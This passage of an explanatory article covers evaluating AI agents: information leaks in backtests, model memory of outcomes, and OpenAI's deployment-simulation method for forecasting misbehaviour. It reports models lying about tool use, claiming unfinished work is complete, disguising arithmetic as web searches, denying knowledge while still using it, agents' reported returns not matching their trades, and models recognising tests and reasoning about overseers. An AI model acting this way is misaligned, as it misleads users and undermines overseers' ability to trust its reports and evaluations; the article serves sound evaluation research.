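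The researchers then measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster on 93 yes-or-no questions, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier error (lower is better) was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The clean pages hardly helped, but an evaluator who missed the leaks could easily have credited the improvement to good research. The test exaggerates the average effect because it used only questions with a revealing page and showed the leaking pages without the rest. The same model also both rated the pages and made the forecasts.

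Replays of older questions are more vulnerable because publishers have had more time to change the pages. In the Google results, 46 percent of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for questions from 2025.

An unchanged page can still leak later information through its position in search results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A fixed archive such as FutureSim's keeps out later edits, but its search tool must also avoid using later information to rank pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, although either may return less useful pages.

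Deleting every page that contains later information can introduce another error. The original version of a deleted page may have contained evidence for the wrong answer, which a live forecaster would have had to weigh.

### Test cases chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can also give away answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is taking the test in 2025, and that the evaluator already has the answer, can deduce that it is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a dataset from Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10 percent in one from Tao and colleagues, needed no real forecasting for similar reasons. They recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed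 any of the possible answers by the time of the test.

Hindsight also affects which companies or customers appear in a test. The 56 stocks in rta-bench-1 belong to companies that are large today, so most of them did well in the past. An equal investment in each returned 40.1 percent in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2 percent. An agent that bought these stocks at random would probably have beaten the index. Similarly, if the subscription company deletes the records of customers who leave, a replay built from today's database contains only customers who renewed.

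Many published evaluations do not discuss these problems. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee et al., 2026) reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025. Only 26.8 percent acknowledged look-ahead bias, and 1.2 percent mentioned survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that survived. Studies that put agents into a simulated or real market seem to do better. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) found that 50 of 80 such studies reported splitting their data chronologically, and 48 reported controlling for survivorship bias.

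### What the model remembers

A language model trained on text from 2024 may have learned how 2022 turned out, even if the replay's data contain no information from after the simulated date. Wang tested this by asking models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods, without giving them any data. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses for 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. They had the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

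Such memories could make an agent look like a good investor until it is tested on a market it has not read about. *Profit Mirage* (2025) introduced FinLake-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of leakage. According to Wang, the paper's main finding is that backtested returns vanish after the period the model knows about. A fall in returns at that point suggests a leak but does not prove one, because the market may also have become harder to trade.

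rta-bench-1 therefore runs the same period twice. In a named run, the agent sees the real companies and dates. In a blind run, codes replace the company names, day numbers replace the dates, and every stock's price starts at 100. The program also masks names and well-known products in the headlines and rescales dollar amounts per share to match the prices.

Across 43 pairs with the same model, period and random seed, the named runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average. That could mean the agents remembered which stocks would rise, or only that they held more stocks.

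### Separating skill from market exposure

A portfolio can make money just because the whole market rises. Its beta measures how strongly it moves with the market, so a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half as much. Wang separates such exposure from stock picking by fitting each run's daily returns to the equation

r − r_f = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + error.

Here r is the portfolio's return and r_f is the return on short-term government debt. M is the market's return above r_f, and S, G and W are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha (α) is the average return that these four exposures do not explain. It may come from skill, memory or another leak.

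In 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's blind runs lost 3.7 percent on average, while the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6 percent. The agent held so much cash that its average beta was only 0.29, and its average alpha was −3.0 percent a year, so the smaller loss does not show skill.

None of the 91 runs, from six models, had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return. Runs in which the agents saw real names had betas 0.21 higher on average than their paired blind runs, but their alphas were significant no more often, so seeing real names mainly led the agents to take on more market exposure.

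Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to random stocks from the same sector on the same day. Without skill, a run should rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Wang then compared whole portfolios with versions in which the stocks were randomly swapped, and the result was similar, with the agents at the 48th percentile.

If the agents had traded on their memories, they should have earned positive alpha in 2020 and 2022. In the blind runs of the 2020 crash, they also held 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak and only 14 percent at its lowest point, a mistake that hindsight would have prevented. A model can therefore remember a period without using that memory to trade. But a single run was a weak test, because its alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14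 percent would have been significant. Agents with other tasks or prompts may also use their memories more.

### Short clean periods and long remembered ones

The most direct way to keep a model from relying on remembered outcomes is to test it only on events after its training data end, but this leaves little data. The standard error of alpha falls roughly with the square root of the length of the test. If it is 7.2 percentage points for a one-year test, it is about 14.4 for a three-month test, and alpha would have to reach about 29 percent a year to be significant. Detecting an alpha of 3 percent a year would take about 23 years of data, and today's models may remember outcomes from almost all of the last 23 years because their training data cover them.

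Even rta-bench-1's 2026 period partly overlaps with some models' training data. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data run to June 2026, which leaves little more than four months without overlap.

The evaluator must also know when a model's knowledge ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its official cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's ended in mid-2021, although its official cutoff is December 2023. Testing either model only on data after its official cutoff would have been safe, but for Llama it would have excluded more than two years of usable data.

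A model may know about events after its official training cutoff. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and at first said it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date of the two leaders' meeting that month. The model may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The researchers recommend starting the clean period a few months after the official cutoff or at the model's release date, which makes it even shorter.

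### Trying to remove the memory

Telling a model to ignore information about later events is easy but does not work reliably. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a date before each outcome. With this instruction, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 percent. In one case, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then predicted the exact price, $55.51.

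Removing the facts that a model reports knowing does not solve the problem either. Of the facts GPT-5 had reported not knowing, it answered 75 percent correctly when they dated from the period its training data covered, and 33 percent when they dated from after it.

Blind runs, which hide names and dates, give a model less to recognise, but some clues remain. For example, a model could recognise early 2020 from a market that falls by a third in 23 trading days. Blind runs also withhold information that a live agent could properly use, such as what a company sells. They are most useful alongside named runs and a direct memory test, because a blind score alone does not show how much the model still recognises.

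Another option is to train a point-in-time model, which uses only text from before a fixed date. It cannot have learned about later events if its training texts are dated correctly. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. The models' accuracy was between 25 and 30 percent both before and after their cutoffs, so they showed little recall even of the years they had been trained on. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a company could not use their results to judge an agent built on a much larger model.

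Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to subtract memory while the model is writing its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data for the decision, and the other leaves the data out and encourages the model to recall what happened. For every possible next token, FinCAD calculates

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory,

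where α now stands for the strength of the correction. Suppose the data give "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which makes "buy" 73 percent likely if these are the only choices. From memory alone, the scores are 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the model no longer favours buying.

FinCAD sets the correction strength, α, separately for each stock and date. The correction is strongest when the model is unusually confident about that date, and weak when its confidence hardly varies between dates. The aim is to remove memorized price moves while preserving the model's general opinions, such as its view that a company is strong.

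The researchers tested FinCAD with five models on five well-known stocks. For the model that changed most, average returns in 2010–2020 fell by 67.1 percent. Results for the three larger models changed little in 2025, after their training data ended, which suggests that the correction was not simply making them worse traders. In a separate test of 11 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between their results in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846. The correlation was already fairly high without the correction, so memory may distort the size of returns more than the order of the models. FinCAD needs the model's raw token scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

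### Auditing the data pipeline

These remedies for memory would not catch a program that shows the agent tomorrow's price by mistake. rta-bench-1 checks for such errors by replaying an agent's recorded replies on altered copies of the market. In each copy, random values replace every price and headline after a chosen day. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay identical, byte for byte. Any difference means later data reached the agent. The check takes little compute because it does not call the model again.

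Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, for a total of 48. The planted errors were:

- matching news by calendar date;
- adding the next day's return to the prompt;
- reading headline times four hours early;
- dating one headline in 20 three days too early.

With cut days at 30, 55 and 80 percent of each period, the check caught 36 of the 48 leaks. It missed the first three kinds in all four runs from 2026. These leaks reach only one day ahead, so they change the data before a cut only if the agent decides on the cut day. The agents decided every fifth trading day, and none of the 2026 cuts fell on a decision day. When Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays without planted leaks.

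The check cannot detect what a model has memorized. It would also miss a wrong date in the stored data, so it would treat a future headline with too early a date as part of the past. Evaluators therefore still have to check their sources and preserve the original versions of records.

An audit is harder when the agent collects the data and writes the backtest itself. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents find data on the web from before a cutoff date and deliver a working backtest of a simulated investor's strategy. The investor revealed the details of the strategy only when asked.

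Of 120 sessions, 25 produced the strategy the investor wanted. In 15 of those 25, the agent kept its data within the cutoff, and in 14 it also avoided look-ahead in the backtest. The delivered trades did not reproduce the agent's reported returns in any of those 14. The investor approved the work in 23 percent of all 150 sessions, including 30 with a model that had no tools, but every approved session failed at least one automatic check.

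## Replaying logged conversations and tool sessions with a new model

A full replay works for news and share prices but not for conversations, because the user's later messages respond to the old model's replies. Evaluators can avoid this problem by stopping after the new model's first reply.

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how the models actually behaved.

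### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the old model's reply and all later turns.
2. The new model writes its own reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any they find to their list.
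4. For each behaviour on the list, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) decides whether each reply shows it. The share of replies that do is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze along with the grader's instructions.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

X → Y denotes the replies of a new model X to conversations that people had with an old model Y. The rate of behaviour c in these replies, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast for r_c(X), the rate when X is in public use. If the grader finds harassment in 30 of 200,000 new replies, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.

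Because the same grader is used before and after release, a close match between the two rates doesn't prove that either is right. A grader that missed half of all harassment would probably do so both times, and the forecast would still look accurate.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore mostly describe ordinary text chat.

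The researchers forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts before the release in March 2026, improved the simulation, and registered a second set on 20 April. Both sets were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April.

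### Changes in direction and exact rates

The researchers first tested how well the simulation predicted whether each behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with a test that OpenAI already used before launches, made up of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

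The difference of five among the large changes came from only two behaviours: extremist replies (three cases) and help with violent crime (two). In the three extremism cases, the difficult prompts produced no extremist replies from either model, so the prompts predicted no direction, and the researchers counted this as wrong. The simulation got all three right, but it found only about one or two extremist replies per 100,000, so luck may have helped.

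Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is also easier than predicting the rate itself, because the researchers compare simulated rates for the new and old models, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. For example, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The predicted direction was right, although the forecast for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the real rate.

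OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 in either direction. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones are common would also get a high correlation.

A better comparison is with a forecast that nothing will change. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The old rate is also the no-change forecast.

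| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

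The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. The researchers scored a forecast p by how improbable it made the real result. If K of N real replies showed the behaviour, the score, where lower is better, is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Differences in this score are largest for common behaviours. The simulation's success with lying about tools and its failure with fabricated facts almost cancelled out. Its failure with calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Because three behaviours largely determine the result, the test can't show that either forecast is generally better.

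The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. Selecting those that did also favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is more useful as a warning of large changes than as a replacement for last year's figures.

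### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before that release. They knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in these releases, so the evidence is one success on a fairly common behaviour.

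The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a drop of about 85% when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate environment error from conversation-mix error, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Any difference between that replay and the real rate comes from the environment, apart from chance, because the model and the conversations are the same. Dropping the subscript c, the whole error is

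r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)],

where the first bracket is the conversation-mix error and the second is the environment error.

Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 30, replaying the new model's conversations gives 15, and replaying older conversations gives 20. The environment halves the rate, and using the older conversations then raises it by a third. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

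The environment contributed most to the largest errors for GPT-5.4. With a perfect environment, no behaviour's error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

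The mix of conversations may become a bigger problem if people start using a new model for new tasks. Even while the same model stayed in service, the rates of many behaviours drifted, often by more than they changed between successive models. This suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the conversations may not have caused all of the drift.

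A new model has no public conversations to replay before its release, but an evaluator can measure the environment error by replaying the old model on the old model's own conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations was off by a median factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its simulation needs to preserve the old measurements until it has checked the old forecasts.

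### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in normal use. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of tests for unwanted behaviour. Conversations with real users should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than prompts written by a tester.

To check this, Williams and colleagues gave full records of conversations and test sessions to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. It classified 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of replayed ones as tests. In each of six groups of conventional evaluations, including coding tasks and mathematics exams, it classified between 98.9 and 100 percent as tests. The copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations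 it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how its overseers might judge it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.076 percent of replayed ones, and 0.84 to 76 percent of sessions in conventional evaluations, depending on the group of evaluations.

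In all these comparisons, GPT-5.2 was replying in real conversations between people and GPT-5.2. With a new model, the earlier replies would have been written by a different model, perhaps in a noticeably different style. The figures therefore don't show whether a new model would recognise a replay of its predecessor's conversations.

### Sessions in which the agent uses tools

Replay is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may read files, change them, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times while working on one request. Suppose the old agent ran a project's tests and then fixed a bug, while the new agent fixes the bug first. The recorded test results show a failure that no longer exists in the new agent's code. If the evaluator returns those results when the new agent runs the tests, the agent may start looking for a bug it has already fixed.

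Williams and colleagues have another language model, the tool simulator, write the response that each tool would have given the new agent. If the agent used the real tools, it might delete real files or leak confidential data, which are the kinds of harm the test is meant to predict. Rebuilding every outside service as it was on the day of the session is usually impractical. They tried the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

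A language model that has to invent every response is not very convincing, so the researchers gave the tool simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new agent makes a call that the old agent also made, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.
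- **The code from that time.** The simulator has a copy of the project's files as they were during the session, in an isolated workspace. If a command needs no network or other outside system, the simulator can run it there and return the actual result.
- **Records of other tool calls.** A searchable database of past calls and responses shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to services.** The simulator can look things up in outside services to work out what a call would have returned, but it cannot change anything.

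The original session becomes less useful as the new agent's actions differ more from the old agent's. Querying read-only services during replay can also cause a look-ahead leak, since a replayed session from March may receive information that someone added in April.

The researchers tested realism by showing a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits seemed to add up.

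This shows that one judge couldn't tell the difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that agents behave the same way in both settings. The tool simulator was also GPT-5.4, so it and the judge may have had similar blind spots. OpenAI ran a more direct check by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and the simulated rates of misbehaviour only just agreed with the real ones within the margins of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI does not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's real sessions.

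### Replaying public conversations

Only a model's developer has access to users' private conversations with it. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting others publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of problems in these replies differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. WildChat can help outsiders learn which problems are common, but comparisons between models based on it are often wrong.

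Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with five models. Replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although people wrote those conversations before the behaviour was known. But for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they offer little evidence about long tasks.

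Another difficulty for outsiders is that companies do not usually publish models' private reasoning, which many graders check for dishonesty. In the work by Williams and colleagues, the average WildChat error for this kind of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without the reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. Developers may also gradually lose this source of evidence if models' reasoning becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

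Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misbehaviour. For 11 of the models, they also had results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates long, high-stakes conversations. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll are not sure why the rankings agree so closely. Ordinary chats may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary mistakes.

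### Later turns and late outcomes

A replay of single replies can miss rare failures. For the GPT-5.4 audit, Williams and colleagues calculated that a new misbehaviour would have to occur at a rate of about one in 35,000 for a sample of 700,000 to almost certainly contain at least ten cases. At that rate, the expected number is 20. They also had to assume that the audit would detect every behaviour that appears ten times or more.

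They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about drug doses, which are 1 percent of the total, and in only one of every 10,000 of those. A random sample of a million conversations would contain one case on average. A sample of a million conversations about doses would contain about 100, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 0.01 gives the overall rate of one in a million. This works only if the evaluator knows which conversations are risky and people already had such conversations with the old model, so it can't find a failure that depends on a tool the old model never had.

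Stopping after one reply creates a different problem, because the old model can influence every user message after the first. When the replayed message is the user's tenth, the new model continues from nine replies it did not write and from a user who was responding to them.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This result, like the modest conversation-mix errors for GPT-5.4, suggests that old conversations are a good enough starting point for predicting how often a single reply goes wrong, at least for the behaviours they tracked in ordinary chats. But the researchers give no figures for the multi-turn experiments, and errors in the environment may have hidden a small improvement. Additional turns also need a simulated user, whose unrealistic messages could cancel any benefit. Above all, the experiments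 measured the rate of misbehaviour per reply, so they provide no evidence about outcomes that depend on a series of replies.

Suppose the subscription company replays 10,000 customer emails and finds that its new agent promises an unavailable price in 20 replies, twice as many as the old agent. If these mistakes are independent, about 2 percent of customers will receive at least one such promise over ten contacts. But a customer who receives one will probably mention it in the next email, and the agent must then admit the mistake or repeat it. The replay contains almost no such emails, because the old agent seldom made these promises. The driving planners had a similar weakness, since their errors accumulated only when they controlled the car.

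The recorded renewals followed the old agent's emails, so the evaluator can use them to score the new agent only by reweighting them, and only if the two agents' emails overlap enough. The table's "emotional reliance" measure also leaves out the late outcome. The grader can identify a reply that encourages a user to depend on the model, but it may take months of conversations to find out whether the user does become dependent.

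## Simulators that generate the later consequences

A replay of single emails stops before the customer answers. A simulator generates the answer, lets the new agent respond, and continues until day 90. Every episode then has a final outcome that depends on the new agent's decisions, but the evaluator has to supply a rule for every customer reaction.

### The parts of a simulator

Simulators of late outcomes have much the same parts. The table lists those parts for the renewal business and for CEO-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent runs a fictional software company.

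| Part | Renewal simulator | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Each customer's goodwill | Customers' satisfaction, price limits and quality thresholds; competitors' plans |
| Response to actions | How much each offer raises or lowers goodwill | Rules that link prices, spending and quality to subscriptions and cancellations |
| Delays | The reaction when a discount ends | Billing cycles, research projects, cancellations that follow earlier mistakes |
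| Chance | Whether a customer logs in today | The number of new prospects each day |
| What the agent can see | Logins and emails | A business database, market research and simulated social media |
| Final score | Share of customers who renew on day 90 | Cash on day 500 |

Suppose goodwill runs from 0 to 100 and equals a customer's percentage chance of renewing. A discount raises it by 6 points at once but lowers it by 10 when the full price returns 20 days later. A training session has no effect at first but raises it by 5 points after 15 days. If a customer starts at 55, then after ten days goodwill is 61 with the discount and 55 with the training. By day 30 it is 51 with the discount and 60 with the training. The agent sees only logins, which are more common among customers with high goodwill, so the discount looks better until it ends.

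At each step of an episode, the program shows the agent the information it is allowed to see, takes its action, updates the hidden state and moves the clock forward. Simulating ten thousand customers gives a renewal rate with a margin of error of about one percentage point. However, this is the rate among simulated customers, and it depends on the values 6, 10 and 5 used in the simulator.

### Where the rules come from

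Researchers can write the simulator's rules themselves. These rules are easy to inspect, and they can cover things nobody has recorded, such as a sixth offer. But if the researchers guess wrong about how customers react, simulating more customers will not correct the mistake.

A second approach is to fit the simulator's rules to a log. The simulator then has the same gaps as the log. For example, the earlier discount log doesn't record which customers were wavering, so a simulator fitted to it would put a policy of no discounts 20 points ahead, when that policy is really 10 points behind.

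Finally, a language model can simulate the environment. Unlike explicit rules, it can respond to anything an agent writes, but nobody can look up the rule behind its response. Many simulators combine methods. For example, account balances may be calculated with explicit rules while a language model writes the emails.

### How a small error grows

Evaluators can check a simulator one step at a time by comparing its reactions with recorded ones. A late outcome depends on many steps, so evaluators also need to know how much small errors can add up.

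Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. If P and Q are the real and simulated distributions over possible next situations s, it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

which is also the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event. Suppose that after a discount 30 percent of real customers log in, 60 percent do nothing and 10 percent complain, while the simulator's figures are 32, 59 and 9 percent. The differences are 2, 1 and 1 points, and half their sum is 2 points, so D is 0.02.

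Now suppose that D is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before and whatever the agent does. Imagine a real customer and a simulated one with identical histories. Because their next reactions have nearly the same distribution, it is possible to pair the random draws so that the two react identically with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If they do, they still have identical histories, and the same argument applies to the next step. After H steps, the probability that they have never diverged is at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Two customers who never diverged have the same outcome, so for any final outcome A,

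|P_real(A) − P_sim(A)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

With ε = 0.02 and ten contacts, Hε is 0.2, so if the simulated renewal rate is 55 percent, the real rate could be anywhere from 35 to 75 percent. If the errors for two agents have opposite signs, the estimated difference between them could be off by as much as 40 points. After fifty contacts, Hε is 1, and the bound doesn't rule out any real rate. The middle expression is tighter, at 0.18 for ten contacts and 0.64 for fifty, but an estimate that could be off by 64 points is still of no practical use.

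This worst case can occur when all the errors are in the same direction and none is ever undone. Suppose that at each contact 2 percent of the remaining simulated customers leave for good, whereas no real customer does. The simulator will have wrongly lost 18 percent of its customers after ten contacts and 64 percent after fifty.

Even an ε of 0.02 is hard to establish. Measuring a probability near one half to within 0.02 takes about 2,400 records, and the evaluator needs that many for every combination of situation and offer that matters. The log may contain few records of the situations the new agent would create, so the simulator's error there could be much larger.

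### When errors fade, and when they compound

Errors usually do less damage than the bound allows, because the effect of the past on people and markets partly fades. Suppose each customer is either engaged or drifting. In reality, 80 percent of engaged customers are still engaged at the next contact, and 30 percent of drifting ones become engaged. In the simulator, the figures are 82 and 32 percent, so ε is again 0.02. In the long run, 60 percent of real customers and 64 percent of simulated ones are engaged. The error in this share never exceeds 4 percentage points, even after fifty contacts.

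It stays small because only half of any existing error carries over to the next contact. If a fraction g carries over and each step adds a new error of ε, the total approaches

ε / (1 − g).

With g = 0.5 that is twice ε, and with g = 0.9 it is ten times ε. With g = 1 the errors don't fade, so they add up to Hε, as in the worst case. Errors can also cancel if they have opposite signs or affect both agents in a comparison equally.

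For quantities such as cash, g can be greater than 1. A company that grows by 5 percent a month becomes 2.2 times as large over 500 days, but 2.6 times as large in a simulator that puts the growth rate at 6 percent. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of compounding in a simulated startup that an agent runs for a year. Each completed task raises the client's trust, which can cut the work on later tasks by up to half. The results of 12 language models began to diverge after about 60 days, and the best model started with $200,000 and ended the year with an average of $1.27 million. A small error in the rule for trust could therefore change the final figures a great deal.

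### CEO-Bench's written rules

NovaMind, the fictional company in CEO-Bench, starts with $1 million and no customers. A run ends early if its cash falls below zero. In each simulated week, the agent can act as often as it likes, using 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also write programs to analyse the company's database.

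Chen and colleagues divided the market into 26 customer groups. For each new customer, the program draws a set of preferences from the group's distribution, including the most the customer will pay and the lowest quality they will accept at each price. The customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price, switches plans if another is better value, and may cancel if no plan is acceptable any more.

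Under these rules, a cut in support spending saves the company money at once but drives customers away later. Unresolved problems lower the quality customers perceive, so some cancel, and dissatisfied customers damage the company's reputation in their group. The simulator calculates the expected number of new prospects by multiplying reputation, market saturation, the effect of advertising and other factors, so a 20 percent fall in reputation means 20 percent fewer expected prospects from the same advertising. Reputation also spreads between related groups, so a failure with one kind of business customer can eventually reduce sales to consumers.

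Competitors add another delayed effect. They periodically raise the quality that customers expect, and they catch up faster if NovaMind improves its product for all customers than for just one group. An agent can't see the competitors' schedule and has to infer it, for example from a rise in cancellations.

Chance could make comparisons between agents unfair. If the whole simulator drew from one stream of random numbers, an agent that ordered an extra market study would change every later draw. Chen and colleagues gave different parts of the simulator their own streams. With the same starting seed, every agent that keeps paying for market research discovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever else it does.

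CEO-Bench came out in June 2026 and has since been revised. In the revised results, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the initial $1 million in the best of their three runs, and even the strongest models did not profit consistently. Opus 4.8 at first had more customers than Fable 5 but lost all of them partway through, a reversal that a test that stopped early would not have shown.

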